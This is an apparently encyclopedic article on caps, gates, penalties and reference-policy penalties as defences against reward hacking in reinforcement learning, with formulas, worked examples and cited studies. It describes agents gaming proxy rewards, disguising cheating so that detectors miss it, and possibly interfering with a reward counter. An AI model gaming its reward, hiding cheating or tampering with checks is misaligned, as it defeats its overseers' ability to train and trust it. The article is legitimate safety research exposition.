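# Reward caps, gates and penalties as defences against reward hacking

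## Rewards, proxies and three kinds of hand-written limit

Reward caps, gates and penalties are rules that engineers write into the scoring of a reinforcement-learning system so that unwanted behaviour scores less, or nothing. They are a common defence against reward hacking, in which the system raises its score while failing at the task the score is meant to measure. Each rule takes only a line or two of code, but it is hard to design because training will favour any high-scoring behaviour that the rule does not cover.

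Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. That number is the algorithm's only information about what the designers want. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop as sampling responses to a prompt, scoring each one, shifting the model's parameters towards the higher-scoring responses, and repeating. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, which may be a one-line answer or a long chain of searches, edits and test runs.

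### Why the score is a stand-in

Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, find a gap between proxy and goal in all three of the usual sources of reward for language models. The first is a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It reduces many kinds of judgement to one number, which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise. The second is another AI acting as judge, whose blind spots carry over into the reward. The third is a program, such as a set of unit tests, which is objective but checks only the final answer, not how the agent reached it. If r\* is the true value of an answer and r̃ the proxy, reward hacking happens when training shifts probability towards answers with higher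 r̃ and lower r\*.

A proxy can work well until someone optimises it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses. If designers reward the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

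The best-known real case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained the agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

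Google DeepMind (2020) later classed the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps toward a goal, and observed that this reward had changed which policy was best. Circling scored higher than racing on the only measure the training used, so the agent had not malfunctioned.

### What goes wrong when rewards add up

Current systems usually combine several payments. The outcome reward pays for achieving the task itself, such as a correct answer. Auxiliary rewards pay for how the agent does it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists response length, format, style and readability among the common ones, and warns that every added component is another surface for the policy to exploit. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

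R = w₁ × outcome + w₂ × auxiliary₁ + w₃ × auxiliary₂ + …

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, built a reward of this kind for an agent that answers questions by searching. It added points for a correct answer and for support in the retrieved text, and deducted points for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and malformed commands. Each term targeted a specific fault. According to Verma, the flaw was that each term counted independently, so the agent could earn points for looking well-grounded whether or not its answer was right.

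Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each cited source adds 0.3. A correct answer with one source scores 1.3, but a wrong answer with five sources scores 1.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same property in checklist-based rewards, where "criteria compensate for one another" and a response that misses the critical item can make up the lost points on easier ones.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers asked it for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. A version trained only on correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens (the word fragments from which such models build text) and got it right. Another version, trained with a second reward for any response under 200 tokens, gave the wrong answer, a boxed "1", in eight tokens.

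Giving the easy component less weight is a weaker remedy than it looks, because the weight that is safe depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p when it reasons at length, while a quick guess is almost never right but always earns a brevity reward w. Careful work then earns p on average and guessing earns about w, so guessing wins whenever w is larger than p. A weight of 0.2 is safe on a problem the model solves 30 per cent of the time, but guessing earns more on one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, met this difficulty at NVIDIA when they trained a mathematics model with a length limit. Cutting the weight on the length reward to three quarters and then to half hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The model clearly began to trade the length reward for other gains only when the weight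 was cut to a quarter.

### The cap

Amodei and colleagues proposed reward capping, the first of the hand-written limits, in 2016. It was one of ten preliminary ideas in their paper for preventing reward hacking, and they gave it three sentences. They wrote that capping the maximum possible reward may be effective "in some cases" because it removes the incentive to gamble on a rare, very large reward. It cannot stop a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes, since doing so earns only the ordinary full reward. They added that designers might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step. The boat, for example, got the normal reward for every target in the lagoon and its excess reward came from hitting targets repeatedly, so capping the reward for a single hit would have changed nothing.

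In its plain form a cap replaces a reward r with

r′ = min(r, c)

where c is the ceiling. Below c the agent earns as before, and above it further effort earns nothing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried a ceiling of 5.0 on the output of a reward model, on the reasoning that very high scores tend to come loose from real quality. They also use a smooth version:

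r′ = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that beats it by 2 points gets 0.88, by 4 points 0.98, and by 6 points 0.998. Further improvement therefore always raises the reward, but by almost nothing once the score is far above the reference.

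The designer has to pick the level and decide whether it applies to one component, one step or the whole rollout. In the smooth version, the designer sets the level by choosing the reference instead of c.

### The gate and the veto

A gate attacks the independence of the terms. Verma gives the general form:

R = outcome + g(outcome) × auxiliary

The function g is near zero when the task has failed and rises when it has succeeded, so a wrong answer receives little or no auxiliary reward. Liu and colleagues use a hard threshold t, giving the full auxiliary reward if the primary reward reaches t and none otherwise. Verma uses a gradual gate. When the answer is scored by F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, the gate multiplies the auxiliary terms by 0 for a score of 0, by 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and by 0.73 for a score of 1. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a partial gate, which caps each auxiliary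 reward at the value of the primary reward while the primary score is below 0.5.

The designer of a gate chooses its condition, how sharply it takes effect and, less obviously, which terms it covers. Verma's gate covers the auxiliary terms, which include deductions for excess searches and malformed commands. When an answer is wholly wrong, the gate removes those deductions along with the bonuses.

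A veto is the all-or-nothing form. Its condition is the absence of any listed violation, and it acts on the entire reward:

R = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is 1 if the rollout passes a check and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole product 0. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this product, with a language model deciding each check. The designer must write the list of checks and supply a detector, the code or model that decides whether a violation occurred.

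### The penalty

A penalty subtracts:

r′ = r − λ × d

The detector's output d may be either binary (0 or 1) or graded, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Clay and colleagues needed a penalty even in a toy task. They rewarded a model for producing a particular film quotation anywhere in its output, and deducted reward for length to stop it from rambling.

A vetoed rollout earns zero, which is often what an honest failure earns too, so an agent that cannot do the task loses nothing by trying a trick in case the detector misses it. A penalty can make a detected trick score lower than an honest failure, but it also hurts legitimate work more whenever the detector is wrong. *IR³* (2026) includes a method that automatically raises the penalty weight λ while measured hacking exceeds a ceiling and lowers it afterwards, though someone still has to choose the ceiling.

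In a penalty, the detector matters more than the weight λ. Some detectors are a few lines of code, while others are more elaborate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model periodically reads the training rollouts and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every rollout. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tests a flat deduction for detected cheating, points out that such measures need some information during training about the true reward or about whether the model cheated. But a designer with full access to the true reward would not need a proxy. In practice the detector is a second proxy, and training rewards the model for exploiting flaws in either one.

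### One example under every rule

The rules have different effects on the question-answering agent described earlier, which receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 per citation. The cap limits the total reward for citations to 0.6. The gate rewards citations only if the answer is correct. The veto and the penalty (λ = 2) both rely on a detector for duplicate citations.

| Rollout | Plain sum | Cap | Gate | Veto | Penalty |
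|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one source | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, five different sources | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, one page cited five times | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, no sources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate deals with the wrong answer, but the padded one still scores highest. The veto and the penalty deal with the padded answer but not the wrong one. The cap reduces both problems, though the padded answer still scores highest. Designers therefore tend to combine rules. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies its score by a gate on essential criteria and by a veto on faults such as repetition loops.

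### Scoring rollouts against each other

What a rule does to behaviour also depends on how the training algorithm uses the number. Many current language-model experiments use group-relative training, usually in the form of an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and the algorithm grades each against the rest:

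advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In Verma's illustration, four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two correct attempts get a positive advantage and become more likely, while the two wrong ones become less likely. Because all four attempts are at the same question, its difficulty cancels out.

If the four rollouts in the table form one group, their mean reward under the plain sum is 1.325. The honest answer with one source scores 1.3, just below average, so training makes it less likely. Under the gate, the mean drops to 0.95 and the same answer is above average.

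Two features of group-relative training affect every rule. First, if all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when a strict veto zeroes a whole group or when every rollout reaches a cap. Second, dividing by the standard deviation discards information about the size of reward differences. Liu and colleagues show that, in a group of two, rewards of 0 and 1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. In such a pair, a penalty of 10 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1 if the ranking stays the same, and two responses at 0.98 and 0.998 on the flat part of a smooth cap get advantages as far apart as those for total failure and full success. Larger groups soften the effect, and some variants of the algorithm leave out the division.

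Different kinds of evidence about these rules support different claims. A proof can establish what a rule guarantees under stated assumptions, such as a detector that never misses, but not whether a real detector is that good. A controlled experiment trains the same model with and without the rule and compares the results on a held-out measure, one that plays no part in the training reward. This isolates the rule's effect, but usually on small models and often with too few repetitions. Verma calculates that if identical runs typically vary by five percentage points, confirming a two-point gain takes about 99 runs of each version. Companies' reports from real training runs show which reward hacks occur at full scale, although a company may change several things at once and chooses what to publish. An audit searches a finished rule for loopholes. Finding one proves that the rule can be exploited,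 but finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

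## What theory says caps, gates and penalties can guarantee

An invented example shows how different rules can steer the same agent differently. The agent answers questions, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for every source it cites. Searching for sources distracts it from the question, so its accuracy falls from 60 per cent with two sources to 58 per cent with three, 50 per cent with five and 30 per cent with twelve. The table shows its average reward under a plain sum, a cap of 0.3 on source points, a gate that pays source points only for correct answers, and a penalty of 0.15 for each source beyond five. Bold marks the highest reward in each column, and training pushes the agent towards the number of sources that earns it.

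| Sources | Accuracy | Plain sum | Cap | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.88 | **0.88** | **0.754** | 0.88 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.750 | **1.00** |
| 12 | 30% | **1.50** | 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.45 |

The plain sum leads the agent to twelve sources and halves its accuracy. The cap and the gate both keep it at three, the gate only narrowly. If the bonus doubles to 0.2 per source, the gated averages become 0.84, 0.93, 1.00 and 1.02, so twelve sources score highest. Under the penalty, the agent stops at five, because a sixth source would add a bonus of 0.10 but a penalty of 0.15, while the first five carry no penalty. None of the rules leads to two sources, where accuracy is highest.

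### What a cap removes and what it leaves

A cap on bonuses limits how much accuracy a reward-maximising agent will give up to earn them, whatever tricks it finds. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and all the bonuses together earn between 0 and c. If the agent's best achievable accuracy is p, it can always earn at least p. A strategy with accuracy a earns at most a + c, so it can earn the highest reward only if a is at least p − c. The loss of accuracy is therefore at most c. In the example, the cap allows a loss of 30 percentage points, and the actual loss is two. A cap of 0.3 guarantees nothing on a question that the agent can answer correctly only 5 per cent of the time, because p − c is then below zero.

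Caps also protect against rare, enormous errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. It studies training that raises this reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible outputs. Whether this penalty protects the true value depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

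Suppose that under the starting model the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Training could raise the average score by about 1 by making one output in 100 score 100. By Kwa and colleagues' approximation, the KL divergence from the starting model would be about 0.09. Making one output in 10,000 score 10,000 would give the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.002. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from rarer, higher scores. If the chance of a score above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the divergence would be about 1 in both cases.

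Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough can make the best policy arbitrarily useful.

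Bounding the reward prevents a few outputs with enormous scores from dominating the average. If scores run from 0 to 5, raising the average by 1 requires changing at least a fifth of all outputs, which noticeably increases the KL penalty. The bound has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues show that if designers bound the average reward instead, a few outputs with enormous scores can bring it close to its ceiling, and the KL penalty is then lowest when the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. All the near-optimal policies are then about as useful as the starting model.

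The value of this protection depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, for unusual inputs with very high scores. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence, for a gain of less than 0.03 in reward. A correct-or-incorrect reward is already bounded. The danger is more plausible where points accumulate without limit over a long rollout, as they did for the boat circling in the lagoon.

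A cap does not reduce the reward for tricks that earn only the ordinary full reward, such as the cleaning robot closing its eyes. It also removes the extra reward for real improvement beyond the cap. Experiments are needed to show how much these effects matter in practice.

An agent trained on a capped reward still maximises the average capped reward, so a cap does not turn it into a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. If the agent reaches the cap 99 per cent of the time, it can still gain by reaching it 99.9 per cent of the time.

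Suppose the citation counter in the example misses one citation in ten. An agent that cites three sources then averages 0.270 source points out of a possible 0.3. A fourth source raises this to 0.294 and a fifth to 0.299. Extra sources now protect the agent against missed citations, and it will add the fourth if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 2.4 percentage points. The incentive to add more shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. In a richer environment, the agent might protect its score by checking the counter or interfering with it.

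Even a true satisficer would not be safe in all conditions. Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, which they note could describe a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable actions. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, the accepted outputs become no better on average than unselected ones as the threshold rises, because almost all of them passed due to a large error.

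### Ranking answers is not the same as ranking habits

Designers use gates to put success first. One precise version of this goal is that every correct rollout must score higher than every incorrect one. A plain sum meets this requirement only if the outcome reward exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest possible bonuses. In the example, twelve sources are worth 1.2 points, so the plain sum fails. A 0.3 cap meets the requirement. So does a gate with no negative bonuses, because a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one gets at least the outcome reward.

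The requirement is harder to meet when failed attempts earn partial credit. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, have a teacher model find the first mistake in each wrong solution, so that training can treat the sound reasoning before it more kindly than what follows. Every token of a correct solution gets credit A − b, where A is the usual advantage of a correct answer and b is an offset that keeps the average at zero. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first mistake get λA − b. The worst case is a wrong solution that runs almost to the maximum length, L_max, before its first mistake. When b is positive, a correct solution of average length L_cor still gets more total credit if

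λ < L_cor ÷ L_max

Correct solutions in their data averaged about 0.3 of the maximum length, so they consider any λ below 0.3 safe in this respect. But L_cor is an average, and a short correct solution can still get less credit than a long wrong one. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, A = 1, b = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, a wrong solution can get up to about 819 units of credit. A correct solution of average length gets about 1,170, but one of 500 tokens gets only 475.

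The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, and the results of Han and colleagues are consistent with that. Setting λ to 0.5 violates the inequality, yet average accuracy on mathematics fell only from 65.7 per cent to 64.7 per cent and answers did not get longer. At λ = 1, accuracy fell to 64.0 per cent and answers grew by 30 per cent. They chose λ = 0 partly because, once λA exceeds b, a solution that is going to fail can gain credit by padding its correct opening.

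Training can favour a less accurate agent even when every correct rollout outranks every incorrect one. The gate with the doubled bonus meets this requirement but still pushes the agent to twelve sources and 30 per cent accuracy. This happens because training favours habits with a higher average reward, and a habit that is right less often can have a higher average if it earns enough more each time it is right.

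What a gate does guarantee is proportional. If a correct answer earns between 1 and 1 + B, a habit with accuracy a earns at most a(1 + B), while the most accurate habit earns at least p. The winning habit must therefore have accuracy of at least

p ÷ (1 + B)

With bonuses of up to 1.2, the gate in the example guarantees only 27 per cent accuracy. Adding a 0.3 cap raises the guarantee to 46 per cent, while the cap alone guarantees 30 per cent. The case for using both rules is strongest on hard questions. Where the best possible accuracy is 5 per cent, the capped gate still guarantees 3.8 per cent.

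Li and colleagues prove an apparently much stronger result, that a gate works for a bonus of any size. Their model has two competing behaviours and a third that gets no reward. The behaviour that seeks the auxiliary reward always gets it, but is correct only with probability η. The behaviour that seeks correctness is correct more often, and gets both rewards together with the same probability η. In one of their examples, the correctness-seeking behaviour is correct 91 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If the two rewards are simply added, the correctness-seeking behaviour gets an average reward of 1.01 and the other gets 1.10, so training converges on the auxiliary-seeking behaviour from any starting point. With the gate, training converges on the correctness-seeking behaviour.

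The guarantee assumes that both behaviours earn the two rewards together equally often. Suppose careful work is correct 90 per cent of the time but both correct and short only 5 per cent of the time, while hasty work is correct 60 per cent of the time and always short. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a short correct answer earns 2, the average reward under the gate is 0.95 for careful work and 1.20 for hasty work. The gate removes the reward for answers that are short and wrong, but the agent can still gain by giving up some accuracy to produce short correct answers more often.

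The limits on lost accuracy, p − c for a cap and p ÷ (1 + B) for a gate, assume that training maximises average reward. Group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation does not quite do this, and Li and colleagues identify where this causes problems. If eight attempts at a hard question are all wrong and one earns a small bonus, that attempt's advantage is 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.01, the same as a lone correct answer would get among seven failures. On such questions, neither a small auxiliary weight nor a small cap on the bonus offers any protection. A gate prevents the bonus from having any effect because it gives all eight attempts zero.

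### When a penalty deters

A penalty works only if the trick stops paying on average. Let H be what an honest attempt earns on average, V what the trick earns before any deduction, d the chance that the detector catches the trick, and P the penalty. The trick pays V − dP, so it stops being worthwhile when

P > (V − H) ÷ d

If the trick earns 1 and honest work earns 0.3, a detector that catches 70 per cent of cases needs a penalty above 1 to make the trick earn less than honest work on average. If it catches only 7 per cent, the penalty must be above 10.

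A large penalty cannot fully make up for a poor detector, because detectors also flag honest work. If they do so with probability f, the average reward for an honest attempt is H − fP and the break-even penalty becomes (V − H) ÷ (d − f). For example, if the 7 per cent detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest attempts, the penalty must exceed 14. At a penalty of 14, the average reward for honest work is 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02, hardly better than doing nothing. If the detector flags honest work as often as it flags the trick, no penalty helps.

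The break-even is also highest on the tasks where honest work fails most often. If the agent cannot solve a task at all, H is zero and the penalty has to offset the trick's whole value.

Detection rates can also change during training. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models open and concealed cheating as having different chances of detection, and assumes that concealment takes extra effort. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 unless the detector catches it. An open trick that is caught 90 per cent of the time earns 0.1 on average. A disguised version that is caught 20 per cent of the time earns 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the extra effort. Concealment is worthwhile whenever the expected loss it avoids is larger than the effort it takes, so a stricter rule can make it more attractive. If designers instead repair the task so that the trick earns nothing, both kinds of cheating in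 the model take effort for no reward.

All these calculations treat one penalty at a time; several penalties in the same reward can cancel each other out.

### Can any proxy be safe for every policy?

One kind of auxiliary reward comes with a guarantee that needs no threshold or detector. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on a theorem from 1999 about rewards of the form

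F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ is any function that rates how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Adding F to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, this is because the agent gains the rise in φ when it makes progress and loses it when it retreats, so going round in a circle earns nothing. A boat rewarded this way for progress round the course would have gained nothing from circling.

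The guarantee ensures only that the best policy for the underlying reward stays the best, even if that reward is faulty. It doesn't help a designer who wants to change the best policy, for instance to make answers shorter. Limiting the size of each step's reward can also break the guarantee. Suppose a designer clips every step's reward to between −3 and 3. An agent that climbs five units in small steps and drops back in a single leap collects 5 and loses only 3, so it gains 2 each time it repeats the trip, which it can do forever.

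Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe in a more general sense. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders under them:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, this happens only when one of the rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or when the two rank all policies identically. Every other proxy is hackable. Restricting attention to policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy does not help.

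This result depends largely on allowing randomised policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth one point of true reward. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no fixed choice of rooms leads to hacking. Hacking becomes possible when the robot can choose at random. If it cleans the attic and the bedroom half the time each, and never the kitchen, it averages 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans those two rooms 40 per cent of the time each and always cleans the kitchen, it averages 0.8 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward, so the better policy scores lower on the proxy.

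The same thing happens with a cap. Suppose three answers are truly worth 2, 5 and 10, and the designer caps the reward at 5. The capped scores are 2, 5 and 5, so the cap creates a tie but doesn't reverse the order of any two answers. But an agent that gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability has a true average of 6 and a capped average of 3.5, while one that always gives the middle answer scores 5 on both. Training on the capped reward therefore pushes the agent towards the middle answer. A cap makes an agent averse to gambles, including those with a higher true average. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point with a step function that looks like a harmless simplification of a smooth hill-shaped reward but is still hackable.

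This means that a cap cannot, in general, make a proxy unhackable unless the capped proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does. A cap so low that every policy reaches it would also prevent hacking, but the reward would then provide no training signal.

To cap the total reward for an episode, the designer must also include the running total in the state, because the theorem covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action, and a capped reward depends on how much the agent has already received. With source points of 0.1 and a cap of 0.3, the running total has four possible values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). The reward for each step is then the smaller of its normal reward and the amount left under the cap, so the theorem applies. A language model's state is the whole text so far, which often already contains the total. But if the total depends on hidden events, an agent that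 cannot see it cannot know when the cap has taken effect.

The theorem does not cover every set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, although finding one may require knowing the true reward. A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, because it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts. The sets of policies that real training can reach may therefore fall outside the theorem. For infinite sets outside the theorem, Skalse and colleagues give one example that permits an unhackable proxy and one that does not.

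Knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable is also not enough to determine how large the loss will be or, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful. In the example with the cap, the loss is 1 point out of 6, which many designers would accept in exchange for protection from jackpots. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The theorem refutes any claim that a cap or gate makes hacking impossible, but it is a poor guide to how often hacking will happen.

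### Does finite evaluation make hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that any optimised agent *will* neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. Their five axioms are that quality has several dimensions, no evaluation captures all of them, agents respond to evaluation, effort is limited, and combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output properly in the next.

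In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. Let w be the true importance of a dimension, r its weight in the reward, and s the share of the agent's behaviour that the reward drives. The agent then acts as though a measured dimension had weight sr + (1 − s)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − s)w, so unmeasured dimensions get less effort than in the ideal division.

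In a small example, accuracy and clarity matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and only accuracy earns reward. With w = r = 1 and s = 0.5, the agent gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.5, so it spends 80 per cent of its effort on accuracy and 20 per cent on clarity. Total quality is 1.34, about 5 per cent below the 1.41 that an even split, the best allocation, would achieve.

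That loss is relative to an ideal agent. If the agent had put only 15 per cent of the available effort into each dimension before training and left the rest unused, training would have improved both accuracy and clarity. The result would still count as reward hacking under Wang and Huang's definition, though few engineers would call it that. The proof shows that imperfect evaluation produces imperfect agents, but it doesn't show that training makes anything worse.

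It is also questionable whether a finite evaluation must leave some dimension unmeasured. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score must lose information because it is one-dimensional, however complex the evaluator is. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, replies to this kind of argument that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. For example, a score that adds accuracy and clarity in the right proportions is one number, and maximising it causes no distortion. Wang and Huang's result requires some dimension to go unrewarded, and that depends on what the score contains, not on how many numbers it has. Wang and Huang also accept that dimensions can improve together, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. This would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

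The model has a further weakness when a reward is capped. Wang and Huang extend their result to non-linear rewards by replacing each weight r with the slope of the reward at the agent's current point. Beyond a cap the slope is zero, which violates the proof's condition that every measured dimension has a positive weight. In the accuracy-and-clarity example, a low enough cap on the accuracy reward leaves both weights at 0.5, and the agent splits its effort ideally. However, the same arithmetic gives the same split with no reward at all, because the model assumes that the agent uses its entire effort budget whatever it earns. The model therefore cannot represent the main drawback of a cap, which is the loss of effort that the agent no longer has a reason to make.

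The argument is more persuasive for agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as well, but their proof compares the agent only with the ideal. It does not show that more unmeasured dimensions mean more harm, and many of them may hardly matter.

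A designer who adds patches should still expect some of the training pressure to shift to other features of the output. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting a reward model's bias towards one feature, such as length or style, can redirect training to other features that correlate with it. The paper traces this to a mismatch between the outputs on which designers test the correction and those that training generates in response to it.

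### Staying close to a reference policy

Caps, gates and penalties all change the reward the agent receives. A rival approach limits how far the agent will go in pursuit of reward by penalising its distance from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The main attraction of this approach is that designers don't have to foresee how the agent might hack the reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives this approach a firmer basis. It defines reward hacking for a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with *lower* true reward than the reference policy. This test is more practical than comparing the policy with an ideal agent, and it makes a positive guarantee possible.

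The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each combination of situation and action, divide how often the new policy produces it by how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1, weighted by the reference policy's frequencies. Let r now stand for the correlation between the two rewards, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

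r × true gain ≥ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The last term is the most that the proxy's errors can contribute. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy at distance χ² can raise the average of that part by at most this standard deviation times √χ². *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound how far proxy and true reward can diverge between any two policies near a reference.

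With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 0.25, errors can account for at most 0.3 of a standard deviation, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If χ² rises to 1, errors can account for up to 0.6, and the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) concludes that training should hold the policy more strongly to the reference when the correlation is weaker.

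The choice of distance matters too. In the earlier jackpot example, raising the score from 100 to 10,000 cut the KL divergence from about 0.09 to 0.002 but raised χ² from about 100 to about 10,000, because χ² grows sharply when very rare outputs become common. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, *Correlated Proxies* reports higher true reward in every environment when training limits changes in the situations and actions that occur than when it uses the standard method of limiting only changes in the choice of action. Using χ² often gave higher true reward than KL and depended less on the exact strength of the penalty.

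In the citation example, suppose the reference policy cites twelve sources once in a thousand answers and five sources once in ten. Always citing twelve gives a χ² of 999, and always citing five gives 9. If the designer deducts 0.05 × √χ² from the plain sum, the average for twelve sources falls from 1.50 to −0.08 and the average for five falls from 1.00 to 0.85. The penalty eliminates the worst habit without any rule about citations. However, citing five sources still scores higher than citing three or two, because the reference policy already cites five often enough to keep the penalty small.

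Wahi points out this gap. A small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already close to the starting model, so distance alone does not determine how vulnerable a system is. The guarantee also depends on knowing the correlation between proxy and true reward, which designers can only estimate from a sample of behaviour they have judged by some means better than the proxy. It covers improvement only over the reference policy, and the penalty applies to every departure from that policy, good or bad. A model learning to solve problems that it almost never solved before has to move far from the reference policy. Han and colleagues, who were training models to do this in mathematics and coding, set their KL penalty to zero.

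## Experiments with capped and saturating rewards

Fu and colleagues tested a hard cap, a sigmoid and several other changes to the same learned reward, and measured answer quality separately. They built the reward model from a small language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number. After training, the reward model picked the preferred response in new pairs about 70 per cent of the time, which left many errors to exploit.

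The policy in the main experiment was Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It first learned to imitate good responses, then trained for one epoch, a single pass through about 33,000 prompts, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a half-written response will earn, and reinforces whatever does better than predicted. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model.

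Without any limit on the reward, the policy ended the epoch writing nonsense. When a user wanted slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".
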